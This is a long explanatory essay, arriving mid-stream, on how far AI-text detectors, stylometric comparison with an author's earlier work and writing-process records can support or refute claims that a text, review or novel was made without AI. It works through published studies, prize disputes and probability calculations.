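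The last row covers the borrowed plot. A person wrote these 50 stories in their own words from a model's ideas, so a prose detector should label them human, and Carbon did so every time. When Carbon judged the ideas instead, it caught 31. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 36, and IdeaLens, a detector trained to find AI ideas, caught 34. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was too expensive to run on the full collection, caught 49. That result is impressive, but 50 short stories from one dataset are a small basis for judging novels. A novel whose author took only the plot from a chatbot and spent two years writing the rest would also contain far less of the model's thinking than these stories do.

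One of Desai's co-authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram, which also gave the project free credits. The main finding does not favour Pangram, since it shows that general-purpose models can match the company's product. GPT-6.1 Sol does so for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price. But the researchers did not score Pangram on texts with human ideas and AI prose, because Pangram ignores AI editing below a certain threshold and therefore defines the category differently. That is a fair reason, but it means there is no Pangram result for the combination on which the other systems judged prose least accurately. ProseLens, another trained detector, recognised the AI prose in only 46% of those texts.

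### Polished reviews

Some scientific conferences don't let peer reviewers use language models at all. Others let reviewers polish their own drafts with a model but not have it supply the content. Saha and colleagues asked whether detectors could enforce either rule.

The dataset started with 3,499 reviews written for conferences between 2013 and 2017, years before ChatGPT. Models then produced more reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human input. Sometimes a model had only the paper and the instructions for reviewers. Other times it expanded a person's main points into a full review, or polished the grammar and clarity of a complete human review without changing its content. Including versions reworded to evade detection, the dataset contains 50,156 reviews.

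Pangram identified 98.3% of the reviews written entirely by models, and GPTZero identified 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the unaided human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. However, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished human reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, although both could have labelled them "mixed". Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the free methods in the test, caught only 70% of the reviews written entirely by models and flagged 4.6% of the polished human reviews.

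If a rule allows reviewers to use AI only for polishing, a reviewer who follows it can still be accused of misconduct when a detector mislabels the polished review. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their drafts with AI and a detector had mislabelled 3% of the results, the conference would have wrongly accused the reviewers who wrote those 2,250 or more reviews.

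A total ban has the opposite weakness. Detectors rarely flag unaided writing, so honest reviewers face little risk, but a detector may well label an AI-polished review as human even though it now breaks the rule. The conference would then catch most reviewers who had AI write the whole review and miss many who used it only to improve their grammar. Those misses matter to someone trying to verify that no AI was used, even if a conference considers them minor.

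When Saha and colleagues had the free detectors take into account the paper under review, the detectors caught more AI-generated reviews but also raised more false alarms. They also compared each review with several AI-written reviews of the same paper and found differences between groups, but the groups overlapped too much to judge individual reviews. Reviewers can break a polishing-only rule by accident, because the model may add new points if they upload the paper with their draft or don't tell it to preserve the content.

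These tests used an older version of Pangram than Desai and colleagues did. Their later experiment did not score Pangram on AI prose with human ideas, so it doesn't show whether the company has reduced the 3.1%.

### The ICLR estimate and the NeurIPS rejections

In November 2025 Pangram estimated that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. Saha and colleagues object that this figure probably includes reviews in which AI did only part of the work.

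Polishing alone would explain little of the 21%. Suppose that every review was either fully AI-generated or a polished human draft, and that Pangram's rates from the experiment apply. If x is the share of fully AI-generated reviews, then

0.983x + 0.031(1 − x) = 0.21

which gives x ≈ 0.19. The estimate would be too high by about two percentage points. Reviewers who polish less carefully than the experimenters did could widen the gap. A larger uncertainty comes from reviewers who supplied the main points and had a model write them up. In the experiment, such reviews were about four times as long as the notes behind them. Some people would call them AI-generated and others would call them assisted, and a single percentage does not show how many there were.

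A flagged review did not necessarily break the conference's rules either. In its response to the complaints, ICLR said its policy required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the output. The organisers used detectors only to select papers and reviews for closer examination. They said they would penalise a flagged paper's authors only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence of a problem, such as false claims or invented references. This protects people from false alarms, but someone who used AI without disclosing it and checked the result carefully would probably escape a penalty.

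NeurIPS relied more heavily on detection in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use. Pangram examined each paper in windows of about 100 words, and the organisers looked at the share it flagged. According to Saha and colleagues, the rejected papers had a large majority of windows flagged, with a threshold of 50% in the strictest case. The organisers also considered the authors' declarations about AI and looked for suspicious submission patterns.

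A polished paper's chance of failing such a test depends on whether Pangram's errors are independent. If Pangram wrongly flags 3% of polished windows and the errors are independent, a paper of 40 windows has far less than a one-in-a-billion chance of having at least half of them flagged. But if something in an author's style triggers the error, it may recur throughout the paper. In the extreme case, where Pangram flags either all of a polished paper's windows or none, 3% of polished papers would fail. The percentages imply about 970 submissions, so even if every author had only polished, this would account for roughly 30 of the 178 rejections, and most would still need another explanation. However, the 3% rate comes from reviews averaging around 350 words, and the rate for 100-word windows could be higher.

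### The theoretical limit

In 2023 there was a more fundamental reason to doubt detectors. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on any detector, however clever its design:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of AI texts differs from that of human texts. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a model's text falls into the set and the probability that a person's text does. TV is 0 if models and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

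A detector in effect picks a set of texts to flag. Its detection rate is the probability that an AI text falls into that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human text does. TV is by definition the largest possible gap between the two rates, so the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, capped at 1. Plotting this maximum against every false positive rate from 0 to 1 gives a curve, and the area under it is the upper limit on AUROC. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595. If TV is 0.9, it is 0.995.

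Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models became better at imitating people, which would push even the best detector towards chance. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that small differences add up over a longer text or several texts from the same source. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's. For one sentence, TV is 0.2 and the limit on AUROC is 0.68. For 25 independent sentences, counting how often the phrase appears raises TV to 0.69 and the limit to 0.95. For 100, TV is 0.96 and the limit is 0.999. Sentences in a real text are not independent, so the gain is smaller in practice, but these added differences still make a chapter easier to judge than a paragraph.

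Both results are mathematically correct, but they don't establish how large TV is for real models. The later experiments help to answer that. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts with almost no false alarms only if the TV between the two groups of texts it was tested on is about 0.97 or more. As models improved, their prose evidently stayed distinct from human prose, and Desai and colleagues cite several studies that found AI writing becoming more uniform. This could change if developers trained models to write less recognisably. The research group Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that detectors sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors.

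The limit still applies to text that a model has only polished. If a model changes 2% of the words in a human draft, the results may stay statistically very close to unaided writing. A longer text makes detection easier only if the edits form a recognisable pattern. However much software improves, it cannot reliably tell whether a particular comma came from the author or the model.

### Images and music

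Image detectors have done much worse on pictures that circulate in public than text detectors have done on writing. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 images that AI had generated or edited and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects, which reviewers collected mostly from news coverage, fact-checks and related social media posts. It scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs correctly accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

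Ten dedicated visual detectors averaged 58% accuracy. They caught 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One that had scored 95% on older collections scored 61% on this one. General-purpose models did better. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79%, catching 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagging fewer than 2% of the photographs.

Small edits are a particular problem. One image in the collection was submitted as proof that someone had cleared a fire hazard, but AI had only removed two parked vehicles from the photograph. Most of the picture was genuine, like a human text with a few machine-written sentences. General-purpose models can sometimes classify an image using facts about the event instead of the pixels. The Chinese model Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. This approach would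 not help with an invented scene on a book cover, which has no facts to contradict. The collection excludes obviously stylised artwork, so error rates measured on it may not apply to illustrators.

Detectors of AI-generated music have performed well in the laboratory but are less useful in practice. Darius Afchar, Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal and Romain Hennequin, researchers at the streaming service Deezer, reached 99.8% accuracy with a classifier trained on real recordings and artificial reconstructions of them. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and Its Challenges* (2025), they warned that ordinary changes to the audio and unfamiliar generating systems could make such a classifier less accurate. If people perform a song, a detector that analyses sound also can't show whether AI wrote the lyrics or melody.

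### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026, two days after the Commonwealth Short Story Prize announced its five regional winners, a writer on social media suggested that ChatGPT had written one of the winning stories, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove". Another user ran the story through Pangram's detector, which scored it as 100% AI-generated. Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction* then tested the prize's archive back to 2012 and reported strong signs of AI in one winning story from 2025 and three from 2026.

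Granta, which had published the story online, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether AI had been used to write it. The magazine's publisher, Rausing, wrote in *Rausing Statement* (2026) that Claude's answer was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", although some passages did not fit the pattern. Rausing also said that perhaps nobody would ever know, in remarks quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Many people mocked Granta for asking a chatbot. Desai and colleagues argue that the magazine was only a few months early, since chatbots can now match specialised detectors.

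Nazir insisted that the story was his own work. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated for a month and cleared all five winners. According to Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), it interviewed them about their creative process and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It used no AI tools, citing concerns about artistic ownership and consent for unpublished work. Those concerns apply less to winning stories that Granta had already put online. Granta ended its partnership with the prize (Somers, 2026, *Commonwealth Prize Review Concludes That “AI Was Not Used to Write the Winning Stories”*). Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June.

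The scores were a good reason to investigate. Pangram's post lists no flagged winner from before 2025, which makes it less likely that the software is just flagging the style the judges prefer. If the false positive rate on these stories were anything like the benchmark's 0.03% ceiling, several false alarms among five winners would be extremely improbable. But nobody has measured that rate for prize-winning fiction from across the Commonwealth, and an unusual feature that triggers a false alarm in one story may do the same in similar stories.

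A score also can't show whether a model composed a story or reworked the author's draft. The Foundation's investigators looked at how the stories came about, so their finding rests on evidence beyond the text the detector scored. But they did not publish the drafts or try to explain the scores, so outsiders can't weigh that evidence against the scores. They concluded that AI was not used "to write" the stories, which is a narrower claim than that no AI was used at all.

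The Foundation said it was confident in its judges and pointed out that at least seven people had read each winning story. Seven readings may add little, because most readers are poor at recognising AI text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, collected 24 recent estimates of how well people do this, and only two were clearly above chance.

The same conflict arose in October, when the Caine Prize for African Writing faced questions about its winner, Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter". Mutsaka reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (2026) that Pangram had flagged the whole story except a passage quoted from another author's poem. An independent forensic investigator then analysed the metadata of four drafts. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stands. Some people on social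 media asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors. This can't be checked against the available error rates, because Desai and colleagues do not report them by the author's background.

### What a clean result adds

How much a clean result supports a claim depends on how dishonest claimants used AI. The following figures assume, as before, that 80% of claimants are honest, and they apply the detection rates of Gemini 4 Carbon to the probability formula. If every false claim concerns a text that a model composed from its own ideas, a clean result on the prose raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.80 to 0.99. If the dishonest claimants had a model write or reword text based on their own ideas, the probability rises to 0.96. If they took their ideas from a model and wrote the prose themselves, it stays at 0.80. A clean result on the ideas as well would raise it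 to about 0.91, though that figure depends on the 50 short stories.

For a picture, Gemini 3.8 Flash would also raise the probability to about 0.91, but an average visual detector would raise it only to 0.83. A publisher that tests both a book's text and its cover therefore learns much more about the text.

These figures assume that dishonest claimants behave like the people and models in the experiments. But a claimant can run a public detector before submitting a text and revise it if it is flagged. Revision does not always work. When Saha and colleagues used software to disguise reviews that models had written from basic prompts, Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them "AI" or "mixed". Still, a claimant who can keep trying is more likely to pass than one who tries only once. Widespread testing may also change how people cheat, since a novelist who knows that the publisher will test the prose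 has more reason to use AI only for the plot.

A published novel remains available for testing, so software that is better at recognising AI ideas or light rewording could later expose a false claim that passed every check at publication. New tests could also wrongly flag honest authors, who would then need evidence from when they wrote the book.

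## Comparing a text with its author's other writing

An author accused of using AI often has older work to compare with the disputed text. For example, books a novelist published before ChatGPT appeared show how the novelist wrote without a chatbot, and a new book in the same style seems to support a claim that no model wrote it. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can measure the resemblance and has a good record of telling one person's writing from another's. Telling a person's writing from a model's imitation of it can be much harder, and a model would learn the imitation from the author's published books.

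### Attribution and verification

Investigators use stylometry either to determine which of several candidates wrote a text (attribution) or to check whether one particular person wrote it (verification). For verification, they compare the text with others that the person certainly wrote. A claim of no AI use calls for verification, since nobody can list every model and helper that might have written the text instead.

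Both tasks depend on habits that writers seldom notice. Patrick Juola, in *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (2013), points out that people can say a salad fork is "to", "on" or "at" the left of the plate. The meaning is the same, but each person tends to use the same preposition every time. Articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which linguists call function words, reveal many such habits, and they occur in every text whatever its subject. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that researchers who want to know what a text is about often delete these words because they reveal so little about the topic.

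### Burrows's Delta

In 2001, the literary scholar John Burrows introduced a simple measure of stylistic difference, now called Burrows's Delta. According to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, he demonstrated it on 25 English Restoration poets, using the 150 most common words in their verse.

The investigator first counts how often each common word appears per 1,000 words of text. The next step converts each rate into a z-score, which measures how unusual the rate is:

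z = (f − μ) / σ

Here f is the word's rate in the text, μ is its average rate across a reference collection, and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate normally varies from text to text. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts across n words:

Δ = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) / n

The following invented example uses three words. Rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

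| Word | Average | Standard deviation | New novel | Claimant's earlier novels | Another novelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (0.5) | 68 (0.8) | 52 (−0.8) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 28 (−0.4) | 34 (0.8) |
| upon | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 (1.0) | 1.2 (0.4) | 0.6 (−0.8) |

The new novel's z-scores differ from those of the claimant's earlier novels by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, so Delta is 0.5. They differ from those of the other novelist's work by 1.3, 1.8 and 1.8, so Delta is about 1.63, and the claimant is the better match. Without z-scores, "the" would dominate the result, because the new novel and the other novelist's work differ by 13 uses of "the" per 1,000 words and by only 0.9 uses of "upon". The difference in "upon" is larger relative to normal variation. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) shows how to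 split such distances into each word's contribution, so a critic can check which habits account for a result.

Delta always finds a closest candidate, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) adapts Delta for verification by comparing a student's essay with the student's earlier work and with work by a random set of other people. The essay passes if the student is the closest match. But if the set had nine other people, an essay that resembles nobody in particular would pass by chance about one time in ten.

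Another approach is to set a maximum distance. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) measured the distance between pairs of Amazon reviews by 2,144 people, using a neural network trained to represent style. Reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people 0.37. The best dividing line was about 0.26. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair 96% of the time, which is impressive for texts of about 700 words. Some pairs still fell on the wrong side of the line.

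### What a likelihood ratio means

A distance means little to a judge. Forensic linguists, who analyse language as evidence, can instead report how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. They do this with a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(finding, if explanation A is true) / P(finding, if explanation B is true)

*Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) illustrates the idea with the word "also". Suppose the American statesman Alexander Hamilton used it 0.25 times per 1,000 words and his colleague James Madison used it 0.5 times. One of them wrote an unsigned 2,000-word essay that contains it four times. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, the probability of four uses is 0.0153 for Madison and 0.00158 for Hamilton. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10 in Madison's favour.

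This doesn't mean that Madison is ten times as likely as Hamilton to have written the essay. That depends on the other evidence too:

final odds = initial odds × LR

If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the final odds are 10 to 1 for Madison. If it favours Hamilton by 999 to 1, the final odds are still about 100 to 1 for Hamilton. For the same reason, a likelihood ratio in a criminal trial is not the probability of guilt. The expert supplies the ratio, and the court has to weigh it with the other evidence.

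### The Federalist Papers and J. K. Rowling

Mosteller and Wallace developed their method for a real dispute. Hamilton, Madison and John Jay published the Federalist essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution, and historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written 12 of them. Hamilton and Madison wrote very similar prose, with sentences averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, and Madison about once in 6,000. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many such words, using 94,000 words of Hamilton's known writing and 114,000 of Madison's, and concluded that Madison wrote all 12 essays.

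One short text can stay in doubt even with two candidates and more than 200,000 words to learn from, as Essay No. 55 did. In a simpler analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose which words to compare using half of the known texts and tested them on the other half, because words that separate two authors well in one set of texts usually do less well in the next. For No. 55, the odds ranged from 18 to 1 for Madison to 1,100 to 1 for Hamilton. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) grouped No. 55 and No. 62 with Hamilton's essays.

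In 2013, the Sunday Times received an anonymous tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown "Robert Galbraith". The newspaper asked Juola to compare the book with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with one novel each by Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He divided it into 11 sections and ran four tests. The table shows how many sections were closest to each author.

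| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Groups of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling came first or second in every test. Juola estimated that a random author would do so one time in 16, since the chance of finishing in the top two of four candidates is one in two on each test. He acknowledged that the tests aren't quite independent, as this estimate assumes, and called the result suggestive. At that rate, about 60 of every 1,000 crime novelists would have passed. Much of the evidence for Rowling therefore came from the tip, which had made her a serious candidate before the tests began. When the newspaper asked, Rowling confirmed the story within a day.

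In both cases, investigators had few candidates and plenty of undisputed writing by each. They treated each text as the work of one person. Juola states this assumption in *The Rowling Case* (2015), but it is false for a novel that a person wrote and a model partly reworded. He also warns that researchers have proposed more than 1,000 sets of features for such comparisons, so an investigator could run dozens of tests and publish only the one that gives the desired answer. He recommends a standard procedure with several tests and a set of comparison authors, which makes such selective reporting harder.

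### Naming an author from a single text

The largest language models can now identify many authors without a list of candidates or samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues tested this with one document at a time, as with the detection of AI text. One set of texts contained about 15,000 anonymous reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, but one of the researchers had helped run it and could check the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

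Fable 5.2 also identified the commenter's username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. Its accuracy was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for people who had not posted there during that year. Across the public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence in its answer.

The model's familiarity with an author explains most of this variation. Without samples, the model relies on what it learned about an author's habits and interests during training, and it learned more about authors who have published a lot. Desai and colleagues gave the models only people's names and asked how well they knew each one. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, identified 92% of stories by authors it reported knowing well, 20% of those by authors it knew moderately, and none of 91 stories by authors it didn't know. A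 model's failure to recognise a first-time novelist is no evidence against the novelist, because it would have failed even if the novelist had written the book without AI.

A model may name the right author because of a text's topic rather than its style. When Opus 5.5 was given only keywords describing the topic of a recent research paper and asked to guess who might work on it, it named one of the paper's authors for 12% of 34 papers. The title and abstract raised this to 53%, and the full text to 76%. Much of the evidence therefore lies in what people write about. An author who supplied their usual subject and had a model write the prose might still be recognisable.

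### How well models imitate an author

People imitated each other's writing long before chatbots existed. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie, he wrote emails to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He deliberately copied her fondness for semicolons, but forensic linguists noticed that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did, as Zeng and Nini (2026) recount in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*.

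Models that see only a few samples make similar mistakes. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o examples of people's emails, text messages and tweets and asked it to rewrite another person's text in the style of those examples. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, although one was often inconclusive. The imitations' vocabulary was more varied than the real authors'. Two of the methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected other people's writing, perhaps because they detected general signs of machine writing.

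Gupta and Ishihara repeated the exercise with six newer models and 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was especially consistent. Five of the models produced reviews that passed as the target's work at most 3% of the time. Reviews from the sixth, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, passed 29% to 36% of the time, depending on the instructions, largely because the model copied. Its reviews repeated about 700 sentences from the samples word for word, whereas the reviewers repeated 58 of their own. A search for copied sentences would expose this in a novel. Gupta and Ishihara also cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues (2025), in which more elaborate attacks fooled verification software up to 78% of the time.

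Models are better at both recognising and imitating authors who are familiar to them. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. It named the target from at least one of two imitations for 74 of the 166 users who were familiar to it and whom it had identified from real comments, but for none of the 149 users who were neither familiar nor identified.

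Training a model further on one author's books makes a much larger difference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models and graduates of leading American writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of prize-winning authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with the same training as the graduates strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers trained a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors, these readers judged the model's passage closer to the author's style than the human's about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. Pangram's detector at the time caught 97% of the AI passages written from instructions and examples alone, but only 3% of those written after the further training. Training a model and generating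 enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author.

These readers compared the model with other people imitating the author, so the experiment doesn't show that they would mistake its writing for the author's own. Chakrabarty and colleagues also didn't test the passages with forensic verification methods, and a whole novel would need much more human work than a 450-word excerpt. The follow-up *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. Many of the writers who learned that they had preferred the AI passages responded that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it. On that view, a false claim of no AI use matters even if the text is indistinguishable from the author's own.

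### What a match shows

A match with writing from before 2022 suggests that the same person wrote both texts, provided the older work is the author's own. If a ghostwriter wrote the earlier novels, a match may only show that the publisher hired the same ghostwriter again. Newer books are a weaker basis for comparison because a model may have helped write them too.

How much a match supports a claim of no AI use depends on who or what else might have written the text. Suppose that 90% of honest authors' new books would match their earlier ones, and that 4.5% of books by other novelists would also match them. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If four in five claimants are honest, as in the earlier examples, a match raises the odds of honesty from 4 to 1 to 80 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. But in a dispute over AI, usually nobody suspects another novelist. If the dishonest claimants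 used models trained on their own books, and 45% of the results matched, the ratio would be only 2 and the probability 0.89. If 90% matched, a match would leave the probability at 0.80. These rates are invented, but they show why a test that distinguishes well between novelists may be much less useful for distinguishing a novelist from a model trained on that novelist's books.

Lighter uses of AI are even harder to exclude. Desai and colleagues had a model reword texts to hide their authors' style. Given 34 stories by authors it knew very well, Opus 5.5 named the right author for 32 before the rewording and for an average of 27.5 afterwards. A text can therefore still be recognizable as its author's after a model has reworded all of it. The hypothetical novel with the borrowed plot and machine-corrected sentences would probably match its author's earlier books too, even though the claim that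 no AI was used would be false.

### What a mismatch shows

A mismatch shows that two texts differ more than the test allows for one author, but not who or what caused the difference. People write differently to a cousin than in a scientific journal, as Juola notes, and their style can change as they get older. A new editor may cut every long sentence. Novelists also change their style on purpose. *How does Burrows' Delta work on medieval Chinese poetic texts?* (2024) cites work by Skorinkin and Orekhov, who found that an author's imaginary writers can override the author's own signal in Delta. A thriller writer who tries a historical novel with a child narrator could fail a comparison without having used AI.

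Suppose a mismatch is five times as likely for a book that a model wrote as for an honest author's book. A mismatch then changes initial odds of 4 to 1 for honesty to 4 to 5, which still leaves a 44% chance that the author is honest. If the author has just changed genre, a mismatch is more likely even for an honest book, so it is weaker evidence that a model was used. An investigator can allow for this by choosing older work in the same genre, if any exists. First-time novelists may have no earlier work to compare, so they depend on drafts and other records.

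Older work can also help an author whose new novel a detector has flagged. If the same detector flags novels the author published in 2015, it is probably reacting to the author's natural style. If it flags only the new novel, style alone is a less likely explanation, although a change of genre or editor could still be responsible.

### Courts

American federal courts admit expert evidence only if it rests on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether researchers have tested a method and published it after peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists widely accept it. Juola argues that stylometry has been tested enough to meet such standards. He describes an asylum seeker who feared persecution for anonymous newspaper articles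 that criticised his government. The immigration court needed to know whether he had written them, and he could offer articles under his own name for comparison.

He made a positive claim, and the obvious alternative was that another journalist had written the articles. Existing tests measure error rates for that kind of question. A court deciding whether a novelist broke a contract clause against using AI would need the error rate for imitations by models trained on the novelist's own books. Zeng and Nini left such models out of their experiment.

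## Recording how the work was made

A novelist and a model trained on that novelist's books may produce pages that are hard to tell apart, but the novelist writes a chapter over days or weeks, with false starts and second thoughts, while the model can finish one in a minute or so. Process records, made while the work is under way, preserve some of that difference, but they cover only the devices and hours that someone decided to record.

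### From drafts to keystrokes

A folder of drafts shows a text at a few moments, with dates from the author's own computer. An online word processor's version history saves the text far more often, and the service keeps the copies, so they are harder for the author to backdate. But if 3,000 words appear between two saved versions, the history may not show whether the author typed or pasted them. A keystroke log does show this, because it records the time of every insertion and deletion, and a replay tool can play them back in order.

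A typing log doesn't prove who composed the words, but it offers clues. People tend to pause, go back and change their minds as they compose. Provena, which records students as they write computer code, lets an instructor look for this. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) cites earlier work on the same course, in which most students whose submissions looked highly suspicious to instructors had typed their code rather than pasted it. Their logs still stood out because they showed little active time and code written straight from top to bottom.

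A single measure, such as typing rhythm, gives weaker evidence. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, looked for signs of genuine composition in the keystroke timing of 4,971 writers and reached an AUROC of 0.83. This means that, given one sample of genuine composition and one that isn't, the test would rank them wrongly about one time in six, which is too often to support an accusation. Condrey also works for a company in this field.

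### How Humanly records a session

In *HUMANLY*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Humanly, an open-source writing platform that combines several of these records. At the start of a session, a teacher, a conference chair or the writer decides whether the built-in AI is off, limited to polishing, limited to chat, or fully available. They can also block pasting and set a time limit, a length and a list of sources. Humanly stores these rules with the session, so a later reader knows what "no AI" meant on that occasion.

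The writer then works in Humanly's own editor, which logs 27 kinds of activity, including typing, deletions, pastes, requests to the built-in AI, and leaving or returning to the page. Software also marks unusual patterns, such as text that accumulates very quickly.

AI agents can now control a browser and type into it, so a separate typing detector estimates whether a person or a program operated the keyboard. The detector uses keystroke rhythm and the way the writer edits, and it gives an inconclusive result if it has too little timing data. At the end, Humanly issues a certificate with the rules, the log, a replay, statistics on typed, pasted and AI-assisted text, and the detector's result. A digital signature protects selected parts of the certificate.

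To test the typing detector, Zhu and colleagues collected 20 writing sessions by people and 20 by an agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each session produced a short discussion essay within 20 minutes. Quality checks removed three of the human sessions. The detector caught 17 of the 20 agent sessions and flagged none of the 17 remaining human sessions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same logs without special training, caught 18 agent sessions and wrongly flagged one human session.

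These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. By the sampling formula given earlier, a detector that wrongly flagged 16% of honest writers would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 17. The test also allowed pasting and AI assistance, and a person who typed with a chatbot's help counted as human. It therefore measured how well the detector recognises who operated the keyboard, so a clean result from this detector is weak evidence that no AI was used.

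The platform's user study had three groups of 30 paid online workers. One group set writing tasks, one wrote, and one inspected certificates. On a scale from 1 to 5, the inspectors' ratings for fairness and trust averaged 4.36. The writers' ratings averaged 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some writers were uneasy about such detailed recording. The inspectors all looked at prepared screenshots, so their scores show that they found the certificates convincing, but not that they could recognise a misleading one.

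### Turnitin Clarity and Grammarly Authorship

Zhu and colleagues consider Turnitin Clarity the closest existing product. An instructor sets the assignment and the guidance on AI, students write in Clarity, and the instructor receives a report on the writing process. With Grammarly Authorship, the writer controls the tool, which runs inside Google Docs or Microsoft Word. Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship* calls it a "beefed-up" form of version history.

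Humanly's developers based the comparison below on their competitors' public documentation. "Not found" means they found no mention of the feature there.

| Feature | Humanly | Turnitin Clarity | Grammarly Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set before writing | Yes | Yes | Not found |
| Log of typing and pasting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of AI assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of leaving and returning to the page | Yes | Not found | Not found |
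| Check for automated typing | Yes | Not found | Not found |
| Signed certificate | Yes | Not found | Not found |

Authorship records nothing in Google Docs or Word until the writer turns it on. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, the tool needs access to the clipboard, the computer's temporary store for copied text, to identify whether pasted text came from a chatbot or a website. Without that access, it labels the source as unknown.

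The categories can mislead. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that Authorship used to list text reworded by Grammarly's own AI under "Typed by a Human". Grammarly then moved such text to "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI". A report from before the change could have overstated how much of the hypothetical novel, with its hundreds of machine-corrected sentences, was typed by a human.

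An honest novelist could also end up with a poor report. Grammarly Authorship stores the record separately on each device, so a writer who continues on a second laptop will see the earlier chapters labelled "Unknown". In Word, the history may become unreliable after 20 pages. Clearing the browsing data for Google Docs deletes the record there. These limits matter little for a student essay, but they make Authorship an unreliable record of two years of work on a novel.

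### An unaltered record and a complete one

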